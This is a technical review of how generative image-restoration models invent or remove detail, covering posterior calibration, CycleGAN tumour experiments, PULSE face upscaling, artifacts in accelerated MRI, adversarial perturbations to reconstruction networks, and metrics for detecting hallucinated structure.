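In Cohen and colleagues' formula, η depends on the divergence divided by the number of pixels. At a divergence of 1, η is about 1.04 for one pixel, 1.40 for ten and 1.75 for a hundred. They conclude that the trade-off is harsher for larger images. But part of this effect comes from holding the total divergence fixed, which requires a closer match at each pixel as the number of pixels grows.

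Entropy power is also an imperfect measure of fabrication. Suppose the true value is always within about 0.01 of either +1 or −1. Its variance is about 1, but its entropy power is less than 0.0001, because entropy power depends on how much room the possible values take up, not how far apart they are. A scan that could show either one loop of bowel or two is a similar case. The theorem would still hold there, but we could infer little about the chance of a second loop from the doubling of a tiny number. *Hallucination Score* makes a related objection, that entropy doesn't separate wrong details that people would hardly notice from those that change the meaning of a scene.

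In super-resolution experiments, Cohen and colleagues compared plain regression networks, adversarial networks, diffusion models and other methods for restoring photographs after a fourfold reduction. No method had both low uncertainty and high realism. Among the best methods, small gains in realism came with large increases in uncertainty, and higher uncertainty went with higher distortion. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of photographs followed the same pattern.

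These experiments agree with the theory but don't test it closely. The realism scores came from automatic quality metrics that don't use the measurement, although the theorem's definition of realism depends on it. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers used an upper bound. For patches of 9 by 9 pixels, they estimated it directly and got similar results.

### Do many samples give an honest picture?

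A sampler isn't overconfident if all its samples are shown. In the ±1 example, a hundred random draws would contain about fifty of each value, which describes the posterior correctly even though each draw is crisp. On this view, the mistake is to present one draw as the answer. *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems* (2026) notes that many papers treat a single sample as the reconstruction.

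Multiple samples can help estimate and reduce error. *What Do Flow-Based Inverse Solvers Approximate?* (2026) tests its own sampler on images with a box-shaped region missing and reports a correlation of 0.65 between the spread of the samples and the actual error. Averaging eight samples raised the PSNR by 2.0 decibels, from 23.79 to 25.82. Eight draws from the true posterior should gain about 2.5 decibels, since averaging them cuts the expected squared error from 2 times the posterior variance to 1.125 times. The main drawback is the amount of computation. *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) explains that a set of samples can reveal ambiguous regions that a single estimate hides, but each sample may take thousands of steps.

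The defence also requires the samples to have the right spread. If a sampler returns +1 in 95 of every 100 draws in the ±1 example, its mean squared error is still 2 and each answer still looks real, but a user would wrongly conclude that +1 is almost certain. Standard accuracy scores can even be better when the spread is too small. Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, point out that the expected squared error of one draw is the squared error of the samples' mean plus their variance, so a sampler whose draws cluster tightly around their mean scores better than one that shows the full range.

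Samples are calibrated if the true image falls in any given region as often as the samples do. To test this, researchers can pick a reference image and measure the share of samples that lie closer to it than the true image does. Over many cases, a calibrated sampler gives every share from 0 to 100% equally often, whereas an overconfident one gives too many shares near 0 and 100%. A model that ignores its measurement and draws from the prior can pass simple versions of the test, so passing doesn't always prove that a model is good.

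In most recent tests, the samples vary too little. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) used artificial signals with a known distribution, so it could compare the samples with draws from the true posterior. It tested three common algorithms on four problems and found none of them calibrated.

Remy and colleagues trained diffusion models directly on pairs of measurements and true images, for accelerated MRI, wave scattering and fluid flow. On a calibration score where 2/3 is correct and lower values indicate overconfidence, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and more training of the same kind didn't help. A new loss that penalises wrong coverage widened the spread of the samples by 15 to 58% and brought all three models into the calibrated range. Individual samples became 0.35 to 1.9 decibels less accurate, while the average of the samples stayed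 as accurate on two problems and became 0.8 decibels less accurate on MRI. On MRI, the new loss worked with the 20-step sampler used in training but failed with 100 or 500 steps.

The choice of sampler also affects how well the outputs reflect uncertainty. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) compared methods for filling in the readings of dead regions in a particle detector. DDRM was competitive in accuracy but overconfident, while DDNM gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration. In *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026), three existing methods filled in a masked part of a face almost identically on every run, though the paper uses this comparison to promote its own method. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared samplers with reference posteriors for four scientific problems and likewise found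 that a method can match the measurements, or the best single estimate, and still misrepresent the uncertainty.

One cause is the way many samplers use the measurement. At each step they have to calculate how well the current noisy image fits it, and they approximate this because the exact calculation is too hard. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (2026) shows that the common approximations are biased in all but trivial cases and that more computing time doesn't remove the bias. The forward model can introduce another error. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models* (Shangguan and Goyal, 2026) shows that if a sampler treats an estimated blur or detector response as exact, the samples leave out the uncertainty in that estimate, and errors in the estimate end up in the image.

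Diffusion models don't necessarily have this problem. Guo and colleagues trained one to generate only the part of a signal that the instrument can't record, using an artificial example with a known answer. The average variance of its outputs was 98.5% of the correct value. The example used simple bell-curve distributions, so it shows that a diffusion model can produce the right spread, but not that this is easy to achieve for real images.

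Showing every sample gives little protection when the samples differ too little. Iagaru and colleagues prove that false details are unavoidable in a consistent model whose realistic outputs all lie close together. They also warn that sample variance can hide hallucinations, because a false detail that appears in every sample looks certain.

Even a perfectly calibrated sampler is calibrated only for the kind of images it was trained on. In the earlier example of an office where only half the desks have a keyboard, it would still draw keyboards far too often.

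## Does the training data decide what is added to a restored image?

If false details come from a learned prior, a network trained on different images should add different details. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this by training networks on sets of brain scans with different proportions of tumour images. One type of network removed tumours from the scans it was given when its training images contained none, and added tumours to healthy brains when every training image contained one.

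### Tumours that appear and vanish

Each network received a FLAIR image of a slice of brain and had to produce the T1 image of the same slice. FLAIR and T1 are two common kinds of MRI scan, made with different scanner settings so that different tissues stand out. The researchers had 1,700 slices, half of them with tumours, and kept 300 for testing. From the rest they built training sets in which the share of T1 images with tumours ran from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three types of network at each share, 33 networks in all.

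The first type, CycleGAN, is trained on a set of FLAIR images and a set of T1 images, with no information about which ones belong together. Its adversarial loss rewards outputs that look like the T1 set as a whole. In this experiment, the share of FLAIR images with tumours was always 50%. Suppose 80% of the T1 images show tumours. A network that translates every slice faithfully will produce tumours in only 50% of its outputs, and the second network can use that difference to tell outputs from real images. To match the T1 set, CycleGAN has to add tumours to at least 30% of all slices, which is 60% of the healthy ones. If no T1 image shows a tumour, CycleGAN has to erase every tumour in the FLAIR images.

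CycleGAN has a safeguard against this. Another network translates the output back into a FLAIR image, and the loss penalises any difference from the original:

cycle loss = |back-translation(translation(a)) − a|

A small cycle loss doesn't guarantee a correct translation because, as Cohen, Luck and Honari point out, the output can carry the information needed to reconstruct the original in some other form. A model can therefore erase a tumour and still restore it when it translates the image back, avoiding the high loss that erasing it should cause.

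The other two types learn from matched pairs. In CondGAN, the second network receives the FLAIR and T1 images together, so it can reject a T1 image that doesn't match the FLAIR image. The L1 network has no adversarial loss and only minimises the average absolute error of the pixels.

| Network | Matched pairs? | Adversarial loss? | What changed with the share of tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | No | Yes | More outputs showed tumours as the share rose |
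| CondGAN | Yes | Yes | The number with tumours was steadier, but the pixel error varied |
| L1 | Yes | No | Little, except that it translated tumours badly when it had never seen one |

A small classifier labelled each output as showing a tumour or not, but it was right only 80% of the time, so the counts are rough. They also leave out partial changes. In some slices the classifier labelled all 33 outputs correctly, yet the tumour visibly faded in the outputs of networks trained on few tumours and grew in the outputs of those trained on many. This happened less with the L1 networks than with the other two types.

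The L1 networks mostly preserved tumours, which they could not have done unless the FLAIR images showed whether a tumour was present. CycleGAN therefore added tumours to healthy brains despite evidence in the input that there were none. It did so because its loss rewarded producing the right proportion of tumours more than preserving whether each brain had one. The training data determined what CycleGAN added, but a different training method on similar images would have added far less.

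The experiment doesn't show which part of the method caused the errors, because CycleGAN differs from the L1 network in its adversarial loss, its lack of matched pairs, and the mismatch between its two sets of training images. CondGAN also uses an adversarial loss, but it was trained on the same matched pairs as the L1 network, and its tumour counts were much steadier than CycleGAN's. This suggests that the missing pairs and the mismatch caused much of the error, and that the adversarial loss alone caused less.

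The L1 network trained without tumours couldn't translate them, but the one trained only on tumour slices handled healthy brains well. Cohen, Luck and Honari explain that slices with tumours also contain healthy tissue, so this network's training data included plenty of it. A network that works pixel by pixel depends on the kinds of tissue in its training data, rather than on the labels of whole slices. In the digit experiment described earlier, a network even restored digits that were absent from its training data, as long as its input was free of noise.

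The scans were synthetic. The researchers also trained only one network for each combination of method and share, so some of the variation may be due to chance. They call their most extreme examples a caricature, but the 0% case is plausible because a collection of scans from healthy volunteers contains no tumours. They advise doctors not to interpret translated images directly, but they don't object to using them as extra training data for other networks.

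### A face that fits the pixels

CycleGAN's output can contradict its input because nothing compares the two directly. *PULSE* (2020), a method for enlarging photographs of faces, relies entirely on that comparison, but it can still produce a different person's face.

The method relies on StyleGAN, a generator that has learned from many photographs to turn a list of random numbers, z, into a realistic face, G(z). PULSE doesn't train a network to enlarge images. It searches for a suitable face among those the generator can already make:

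1. It picks a random list z and generates a face from it.
2. It shrinks the face to the size of the input and compares the two.
3. It adjusts z slightly so that the shrunken face is closer to the input.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the match is good, and returns the full-size face.

Written as a formula, the search looks for

the z that minimises ‖shrink(G(z)) − y‖, with ‖z‖ = √d

where y is the small photograph and d is the number of entries in z. The condition on the length of z keeps the faces realistic. If z has 512 entries, each drawn from a bell curve with variance 1, almost every such list has a length between 21 and 24, close to √512 ≈ 22.6. The generator learned to make faces from lists like these, so a list of a very different length might match the small photograph without producing a believable face.

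If the input measures 16 by 16 pixels and the output 1,024 by 1,024, each input pixel is the average of 4,096 output pixels. An eye may cover two or three input pixels, which record roughly how dark that part of the face is but not the shape of the eyelid. A great many faces shrink to nearly the same 256 pixels. The search stops at one of them, and a different random start can lead to another. The result is consistent, because it shrinks to the input, and realistic, because it comes from a face generator, but it doesn't necessarily show the person who was photographed.

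The training photographs determine which faces the generator can make. If it can't make the true face, the search can only find a substitute. The training photographs also affect which of the matching faces the search is likely to reach. A dark patch in a small photograph can come from dark skin or poor light. If most people in the training photographs have light skin, more of the random starts will lie near light-skinned faces, and the search is more likely to end at a light-skinned face in shadow.

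The search favors a close match and, apart from the limit on the length of z, ignores how common a face is, so it isn't equivalent to drawing from the posterior. It may stop at an unusual face because that was the nearest match to its starting point. So even if a generator's collection represented the population perfectly, the returned faces might not appear in the right proportions.

Researchers used to call this task "face hallucination" without meaning it as criticism, and *PULSE* cites a 2014 survey with that phrase in its title. The name suits a method that supplies a plausible face. Using that face as evidence of identity is a problem because, if an investigator compares it with a database, any match depends partly on features that the generator supplied.

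### False structures in hospital scans

Reports from medical practice confirm that trained networks add false structures to real scans, but they seldom include the cause. In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, entrants reconstructed MRI scans from incomplete data, with the complete scans as a reference. Iagaru and colleagues note that even some of the highest-ranked entries contained hallucinations. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces an example in which the network added a sulcus, a groove in the brain's surface. It also shows a knee scan from another study in which a network removed the evidence of a torn meniscus.

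A network trained on thousands of brain images might be expected to add an extra groove. But the groove could also come partly from the patient's own scan. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a scanner skips measurements, the raw image contains displaced copies of real structures. A network could sharpen the faint copy of a real groove into a second groove, which would look crisp because of the network's training.

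Hakim, Rohner and colleagues evaluated Deep Resolve Boost, a method in clinical use. They found new artifacts in 84.8% of accelerated sequences and more pronounced existing artifacts in 27.3%. The problems were most common in the brainstem and the deep grey matter, and the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were harder to make out than in standard scans. Yet they rated the image quality as good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and as unchanged or better than in the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. If the last figure and the 84.8% refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% of them had new artifacts and no loss of overall quality. The accelerated images of the two patients with false signals in the temporal lobes also looked slightly better overall and had less noise.

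We can't tell from these numbers how much of the trouble comes from training images. The accelerated and standard images came from separate scans, so the patient's movement or the scanner could have caused some of the differences. To trace an artifact to the training data, researchers would have to retrain the network on other scans, as Cohen, Luck and Honari did, and process the same measurements again.

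Granstedt and colleagues' review of medical devices cites a 2024 case report by Bosbach and colleagues on an accelerated MRI scan of a joint. The deep-learning reconstruction inserted a false delamination, in which cartilage appears to have come away from the bone. A surgeon might treat a real delamination, so a false one could lead to unnecessary treatment. The case shows that this error can happen in a clinic, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

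Granstedt and colleagues offer a general explanation, which is that a network may compensate for missing measurements with knowledge that isn't specific to the person being scanned. They expect hallucinations whenever the training data can't determine the right answer. One example is a network that has to produce a CT image from a PET scan, which measures quite different physical properties of the body. Another is a patient whose disease was absent from the training set. Even when a network follows its input closely, features unrelated to that input can be wrong.

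They also list causes largely unrelated to the training images. A network may compress its input so much that it loses important information, or it may use too small an area around each pixel to identify a structure. The loss function matters too, as the CycleGAN experiment showed.

The more data is missing, the more the prior can shape the image. According to Çukur and colleagues, reconstructions become more prone to hallucination as scans get faster and collect less data. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) warns that lesions may appear or disappear at very high acceleration. A network can therefore be fairly safe at one scanning speed and unsafe at another, even with the same training.

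### False structure without training images

Older reconstruction methods use priors that people wrote down as rules, and these can also create structure. Many such methods choose the image x that minimises

‖y − Ax‖² + λR(x)

The first term is the mismatch with the measurement, and R(x) penalizes images that break the rule. The weight λ sets the balance between them. A learned prior can replace R, so the formula covers both approaches.

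A written rule can invent an edge without any training images. Suppose the true brightness of five pixels in a row rises evenly, (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1), but the instrument records only the first and last pixels. If the rule penalises every change between neighbours equally, the true image is penalised for four changes and (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) for one. The method therefore produces a sharp edge instead of the real gradual slope. The edge could equally have been in any of three other places, and all four versions match the two recorded pixels.

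Total variation, a widely used penalty, adds up the sizes of the changes instead of counting them. In this example both images have a total change of 1, so the penalty doesn't favour either. Çukur and colleagues report that on real scans total variation can produce blocky artifacts, because it overemphasises the image features that fit the rule. When they reconstructed one brain image by several methods, a method based on a written rule reduced the noise but left block-like patterns. The network trained on complete scans removed the artifacts best, but added a few subtle synthetic features.

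Both kinds of prior can therefore add things that aren't there, but the results look different. Written rules tend to leave blocks, blur or weakened detail, while a learned prior may add features that were common among the training subjects but that the patient doesn't have. Clinicians know the typical faults of older methods and can respond to them. For example, Granstedt and colleagues describe a radiologist who thinks a lesion looks too smooth and switches off the smoothing. They argue that a network could make fewer harmful errors than an older device and still lead to worse outcomes for patients, because its errors would be harder to notice.

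False structure can also enter through the measurement, as it did when phase noise produced the same shape in both learned and unlearned reconstructions. Another source is a different image of the same patient. Some networks reconstruct several kinds of MRI scan together because the scans show the same anatomy. Çukur and colleagues warn that if the scans aren't aligned, features can leak from one into another. A leaked feature is part of the patient's real anatomy, but it appears in an image that doesn't support it.

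### A tiny change to the input

Buğday and colleagues kept the trained networks fixed and changed only the measurements. They wanted each network to draw a short white line in the middle of a scan. They first added the line to the network's normal output to make a target image, then searched for a tiny change to the raw data that would make the network produce that target. The search minimised two errors:

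total error = difference from the target where the line should be + difference from the normal output everywhere else

The researchers tested a U-Net and VarNet, a network designed for MRI reconstruction, on brain and knee scans from the fastMRI collection. The procedure took 150 steps per scan and could change each raw value by at most one millionth on the data's own scale. To check that the change was invisible, the researchers also converted the raw data into images with a plain mathematical transform that uses no network or prior.

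The table gives the average differences between the original and altered scans, as a normalised root-mean-square error. "Multi-coil" scans combine signals from several receivers.

| Network and scans | Difference with the plain transform | Difference in the network's output |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 |
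| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The networks enlarged the change roughly tenfold or more, although the results varied widely from scan to scan. When the researchers compared each output with a total-variation reconstruction, they couldn't use standard image-quality scores to tell the attacked scans from the clean ones.

The training data stayed the same throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the line appeared in one output and not the other. The researchers chose the line's shape and position, and say they could have chosen a square or a circle instead. So a trained network can be made to add arbitrary shapes, not only what was common in its training images.

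Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary noise could trigger similar errors, but they didn't test it. They searched for the most damaging change, which random noise is unlikely to resemble. In data with 65,536 values, the part of a random disturbance that points in any one chosen direction is typically only about 1/256 of its total size. There may be many harmful directions, and Gottschling and colleagues proved that the chance of failure isn't zero, but searching for the most damaging change doesn't measure that chance.

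It is also unclear whether this weakness is specific to trained networks. The team expected older methods to resist such changes but didn't test this. They cite a 2021 study by Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, which found that both networks and older methods were vulnerable to changes designed for them. A 2022 study by Genzel, Macdonald and März instead found that networks were resilient, and described total variation, an older method, as provably robust. Buğday and colleagues think that most of the evidence favours the older methods, but that researchers haven't reached a consensus.

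The attack's search penalised any change outside the target area, but distortions often spread well beyond it. In knee scans, the shape of the joint changed. In brain scans, the distortions tended to look like grooves that didn't exist. A network trained on brains would be expected to draw grooves, so the learned prior may have shaped the distortions even though the altered input triggered them. Running the same attack on a network trained on other kinds of images would show whether the grooves came from the training data.

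## How can false detail in a restored image be detected?

Developers usually check restoration models with automatic quality scores, but most of these scores detect invented detail poorly. In *VHA*, Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026) compared the scores with human judgement. They shrank 90 photographs from 512 by 512 pixels to 128 by 128 and used six generative models to enlarge them again, producing 540 outputs. They asked 200 people to compare outputs with the original photographs and rate the hallucination in each output from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), ignoring differences in sharpness or noise. Each output received about 20 ratings.

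The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the outputs matched the human ranking. A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relation.

| Score | What it measures | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Difference from the original, pixel by pixel | 0.16 |
| SSIM | Difference from the original in local brightness, contrast and pattern | 0.01 |
| LPIPS | Difference from the original in a neural network's features | 0.08 |
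| CLIP distance | The same, with a network trained on pictures and captions | 0.28 |
| MUSIQ | How good the output looks, without the original | −0.01 |

PSNR depends on the average squared error over all the pixels, so a small false structure hardly affects it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a model adds a false spot of 8 by 8 pixels to a 512 by 512 image, with an error of 0.5 in each of those pixels, the PSNR is about 42 decibels. An output with no false structure but an error of 0.02 in every pixel gets only 34 decibels, although few people would notice the error. In one of the study's examples, the output with the higher PSNR had turned a building into a rock formation.

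MUSIQ scores an image without comparing it to the original, so a sharp invented texture can raise the score. In one case, it favoured an output that had changed the texture of a piece of knitting.

All six models in the study produce sharp images, so the results show that these scores rank sharp outputs poorly, but not that PSNR fails to distinguish sharp outputs from blurred ones. The raters saw the original photograph but not the small version given to the models, so they judged whether details were false, not whether the input supported them.

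### Mapping the part that the instrument didn't record

Bhadra and colleagues designed a map that shows where a reconstruction's prior has introduced errors. It uses the split described earlier, between the part of an image that the instrument records and the part that is invisible to it:

1. Calculate the image that the measurement supports without any prior, leaving the invisible part blank. In the formulas below this is A⁺y, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to running the instrument backwards.
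2. Split the model's output into its recorded part and its invisible part.
3. Compare the recorded part with A⁺y, and the invisible part with that of the true image.

measurement map = recorded part of output − A⁺y

null-space map = invisible part of output − invisible part of true image

The null-space map includes only pixels where the part of the output invisible to the instrument isn't zero. With real instruments, researchers can also count a signal as invisible if it is recorded too weakly to recover from the noise.

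In the two-pixel example, suppose the true image is flat grey, (0.5, 0.5), and the instrument reads 0.5. Then A⁺y is also (0.5, 0.5).

| Model's output | Measurement map | Null-space map |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2), too dark | (−0.3, −0.3) | (0, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.8), a false edge | (0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.3) |

Anyone with the measurement and the forward model can calculate the first map. Only the second map shows the false edge, and calculating it requires the true image.

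The researchers tested the null-space map on simulated MRI scans with a third of the usual data. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 brain images from adults and tested it on 69 images from adults and 69 from children. For comparison, they used total variation and deep image prior, two methods that don't learn from other people's scans. Deep image prior fits an untrained network to a single measurement.

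A raw map contains many faint, scattered differences. To find coherent structures, the researchers smoothed each map, kept its strongest 5%, and discarded regions smaller than 100 pixels. They measured similarity to the true image inside the remaining regions using SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Adults, median SSIM | Children, median SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained on adults | 0.84 | 0.75 |
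| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net was clearly the best method on adults but lost that advantage on children. The other two methods did slightly better on children than on adults. In one child's scan, the U-Net added distinct structures that neither of the other methods produced, and the map marked them. This is good evidence that a learned prior can add false detail when the images change. It doesn't show that age was the cause, because the children's scans also came from different scanners and from a study of epilepsy surgery.

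The rule for marking regions keeps the strongest 5% of each map, however weak, so even a nearly perfect image can have marked regions. Kc and colleagues add that there is no general rule for choosing the cut-off, and that developers often lack the full details of the scanner needed to write down A. Splitting a large image can also take too much computer memory, although approximate methods exist.

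The maps are also less useful for noise removal. If the instrument records every pixel and only adds noise, no part of the image is invisible to it, so the null-space map is empty. The measurement map is then the output minus the noisy image, which mixes the noise that the model correctly removed with anything it invented. *Hallucination Index* (Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to the null-space map and proposes a different measure, described below.

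### Comparing small patches, frequency by frequency

sFRC, a method developed by Kc and colleagues, doesn't require the data the instrument recorded. It compares an output with a reference image in small patches, so that a large, faithful area can't hide a local error. Using patches was not enough by itself. When the researchers applied SSIM and two other common scores to individual patches, they found no pattern that separated hallucinated patches from faithful ones.

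They therefore split each patch into waves. Slow waves carry broad shapes, fast waves carry edges and noise, and waves in between carry small structures. A ring is the set of all waves of about the same frequency, in every direction. For each ring q, sFRC calculates the Fourier ring correlation:

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ describe the strength and position of each wave in the two patches, the star marks a complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. The result is 1 if the waves match and near 0 if they are unrelated. The denominator cancels overall strength, so the result is still 1 if all the waves in a ring are half as strong as they should be.

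The steps for the enlarged CT scans were:

1. Take patches of 64 by 64 pixels from the same place in the output and the original.
2. Calculate the FRC for each ring, from slow waves to fast ones.
3. Find the frequency at which the FRC falls below 0.5, which is where the two patches stop agreeing.
4. Flag the patch if this frequency is at or below a threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers consulted a medical officer and marked three kinds of false detail in five images: plaque-like structures, indentations, and distortions of small structures. They found the frequency at which each marked patch stopped agreeing with the original and used the highest, 0.35 waves per millimetre, as the threshold. They then lowered it to 0.33, which still caught all three kinds.

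sFRC flags a patch if the output and the original stop agreeing on patterns about 3 millimetres wide or wider. Shrinking the scan by a factor of four preserved patterns down to about 3.8 millimetres, so the threshold is slightly finer than the finest detail the network received. A finer threshold would flag more patches, including more that are faithful to the original.

The network had learned from smooth images. CT software can turn the same raw data into a smooth or sharp image, depending on a filter called the kernel. The researchers tested the network on both versions of one patient's scan, each with 12,032 patches. sFRC flagged 451 patches (3.7%) in the smooth version and 787 (6.5%) in the sharp one. The anatomy was identical, so the change of kernel must have caused the higher rate.

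Part of the increase could have come from the sharp images being harder to match. The researchers also enlarged both versions by bicubic interpolation, a standard formula that blends neighbouring pixels without any training. The flagged rate for bicubic enlargement rose only from 36.8% to 39.0%, while the network's rose by about three quarters. This suggests that the unfamiliar kernel caused much of the increase in the network's errors.

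sFRC responds to any mismatch at the chosen frequencies, including lost detail, so the flagged rate of 6.5% isn't the rate at which the network invents things. Bicubic interpolation blurs an image without adding new structures, yet sFRC flagged about ten times as many patches in the bicubic images as in the network's outputs.

The same study gives further evidence against the usual scores, PSNR and SSIM. A second network, SR-WGAN, scored higher than the first on both for both versions of the scan, yet sFRC flagged more of its patches, 4.2% in the smooth version and 7.5% in the sharp one. The researchers say this could mean either more hallucinations or more false alarms.

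For MRI, they set the threshold using one of Bhadra and colleagues' maps instead of expert markings, then tested scans from four children. In images reconstructed from a third of the data, sFRC flagged 22% of patches from the U-Net and 21% from total variation, so by this measure the learned prior did about as well as the written rule. It flagged 1% of patches in plain reconstructions from nearly complete data, although their average PSNR was only about 2.4 decibels higher than the U-Net's.

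A medical officer helped review the flagged MRI patches and found anomalies in the great majority, but the study didn't measure how often sFRC raises false alarms or misses errors. It did miss some visible errors, which it flagged only in neighbouring slices of the scan. It can also miss a false structure spread over several patches if the structure changes each patch too little. In a third experiment, on CT scans with few viewing angles, sFRC flagged nothing at a threshold of 0.33. At 0.50, with smaller patches, it flagged several regions, including some with bowel anomalies that the researchers confirmed with the medical officer.

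### Comparing many outputs with ordinary noise

Tivnan and colleagues start from the idea that ordinary noise isn't hallucination. If a model's outputs vary only as much as the true image would with some plain noise added, the model has invented nothing. Their Hallucination Index measures the departure from this ideal:

1. Take a true image, simulate 64 noisy measurements of it, and restore each one.
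2. Calculate the average of the 64 outputs and the pattern of variation around it.
3. Do the same for the true image with plain noise at the level that the outputs are supposed to contain.
4. Calculate the Hellinger distance between the two distributions, p for the outputs and q for the reference:

H = √(1 − ∫√(p·q))

The index is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

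The researchers tested the index on electron microscope images of neurons, using a diffusion model that can stop before it has removed all the noise. More denoising steps reduced the mean squared error but raised the index, while better measurements lowered both. They conclude that a model hallucinates more when it denoises more aggressively.

Part of that rise may come from the formula, which measures false structure relative to the remaining noise. The index can therefore rise even if the model adds no new false structure. Suppose that a single pixel is wrong by 0.1 on average, and that the outputs and the reference have the same bell-curve noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the index is 34%. If denoising reduces the standard deviation to 0.025 without changing the error, the index rises to 93%. At the extreme, as Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge, any model meant to return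 a noise-free image scores 100%. They defend this result by arguing that none of the variation left in such outputs is noise.

The index also gives one number for a whole distribution. *CHEM* objects that such measures describe an entire model, and Kc and colleagues argue that a single number can miss a local error. When they calculated a Hellinger distance for their four MRI scans, the U-Net's images from a third of the data scored slightly better (0.230) than the plain reconstructions from nearly complete data (0.264). *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025) recommends calculating the index over small patches instead. In its examples of PET scans denoised by two models, the images with the lower index had fewer false details.

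### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so researchers can ask it to rate images as a person would. For *Hallucination Score*, researchers gave GPT-4o a small photograph, the enlarged version and the original, along with written criteria. The model returned a score from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none) and an explanation.

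Eleven people rated 276 of the same images, and GPT-4o's scores differed from their average by about as much as individual people's scores did. This is a fairly weak test, because if most images average around 3, a judge who gives every image a 3 will also be close to the average.

Ryou and colleagues tested whether such ratings put images in the right order. They gave the same prompt to a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human ratings from their own study. The correlation for GPT-4o might be higher or lower.

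The definition behind *Hallucination Score* always counts details that couldn't have been present in the small photograph as hallucinations. Details that merely differ from the original count only to the extent that people would recognise them as wrong, so a new texture that nobody would notice is acceptable. This makes sense for a phone camera's digital zoom, but is less suitable for a medical scan, where the most dangerous false details may be the ones that look normal.

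VHA, the method that Ryou and colleagues propose, breaks the judgement into specific questions:

1. A vision-language model lists visible features of the original and, separately, of the output. It covers the scene, objects, text, colours, edges and textures, with at most 18 features per image.
2. It writes a question with a short answer for each feature.
3. It calculates how probable that answer is when it receives the original, when it receives the output, and when it receives no image.
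4. VHA adds up the evidence of lost and added content.

The score for an answer a and an image I is

s(I) = log P(a | question, I) − log P(a | question)

with the logarithms averaged over the parts of the answer. For questions about the original, VHA averages the drop in s from the original to the output, which shows lost or altered content. For questions about the output, it averages the drop from the output to the original, which shows added content. In this second case it ignores drops smaller than 0.5 and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. The final score is the sum of the two averages.

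Suppose that an output shows a false keyboard. The model gives the answer "keyboard" a probability of 0.60 with the output, 0.05 with the original and 0.10 with no image. Then s is 1.79 for the output and −0.69 for the original, a drop of 2.48, which leaves 1.98 after the subtraction. The no-image probability cancels out of the drop, but VHA also uses it to filter questions. VHA counts a question about the output only if the answer is more likely with the output than with no image. This removes some answers that the model would have guessed anyway.

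Averaging has the same disadvantage here as in PSNR. If the keyboard is the only false detail among 18 questions, it adds just 0.11 to the score. But VHA keeps the result for each question, so a user can see which detail caused the problem.

VHA had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings. The correlation was 0.52 with only the questions about the original and 0.47 with only those about the output, so both sets of questions help. Questions about scenes, objects and text were much more useful on their own (0.54) than questions about colours, edges and textures (0.20).

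Each comparison took 101 seconds, so the researchers trained a much smaller network, VHA+, to predict the scores from pairs of images in 17 milliseconds. Its correlation was 0.66, slightly higher than the slower method's. VHA+ may have averaged out some of the errors in the scores it learned from, but with 540 outputs the difference could also be partly chance. VHA+ compares features from a network called DINOv3, and the same kind of comparison without the extra training reached a correlation of only 0.08.

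These methods and sFRC treat blur very differently. On one set of photographs, GPT-4o gave bicubic enlargements an average of 4.67 out of 5, while the outputs of three generative models averaged between 2.5 and 3.4. VHA also rated bicubic enlargements as less hallucinated than the outputs of all six generative models, even though it counts lost content. Yet sFRC flagged bicubic enlargements of CT scans far more often than a network's outputs. Making a model's outputs blurrier could therefore improve its score on one measure and worsen it on another.

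### What is possible without the true image

Nearly all these methods compare the output with a true image, which a hospital or a camera user doesn't have.

| Method | True image? | Forward model? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement map | No | Yes | Low noise, or a way to allow for it |
| Null-space map | Yes | Yes | A cut-off for marking regions |
| sFRC | Yes | No | Errors marked by experts, or a null-space map, to set the threshold |
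| Hallucination Index | Yes | Yes, to simulate measurements | Many restorations of the same image |
| *Hallucination Score* | Yes | No | A vision-language model and the small photograph |
| VHA | Yes | No | A vision-language model |
| VHA+ | Yes | No | Training on VHA's scores |

The measurement map is the only one of these maps that works without a true image. It reveals outputs that contradict the measurement, but Bhadra and colleagues note that developers can prevent such errors by designing the model so its outputs must agree with the data. The remaining errors are then in the null space, which this map doesn't cover. Iagaru and colleagues' feasible-set test can estimate how large a false detail the measurement would allow, but it can't determine whether a particular output contains one.

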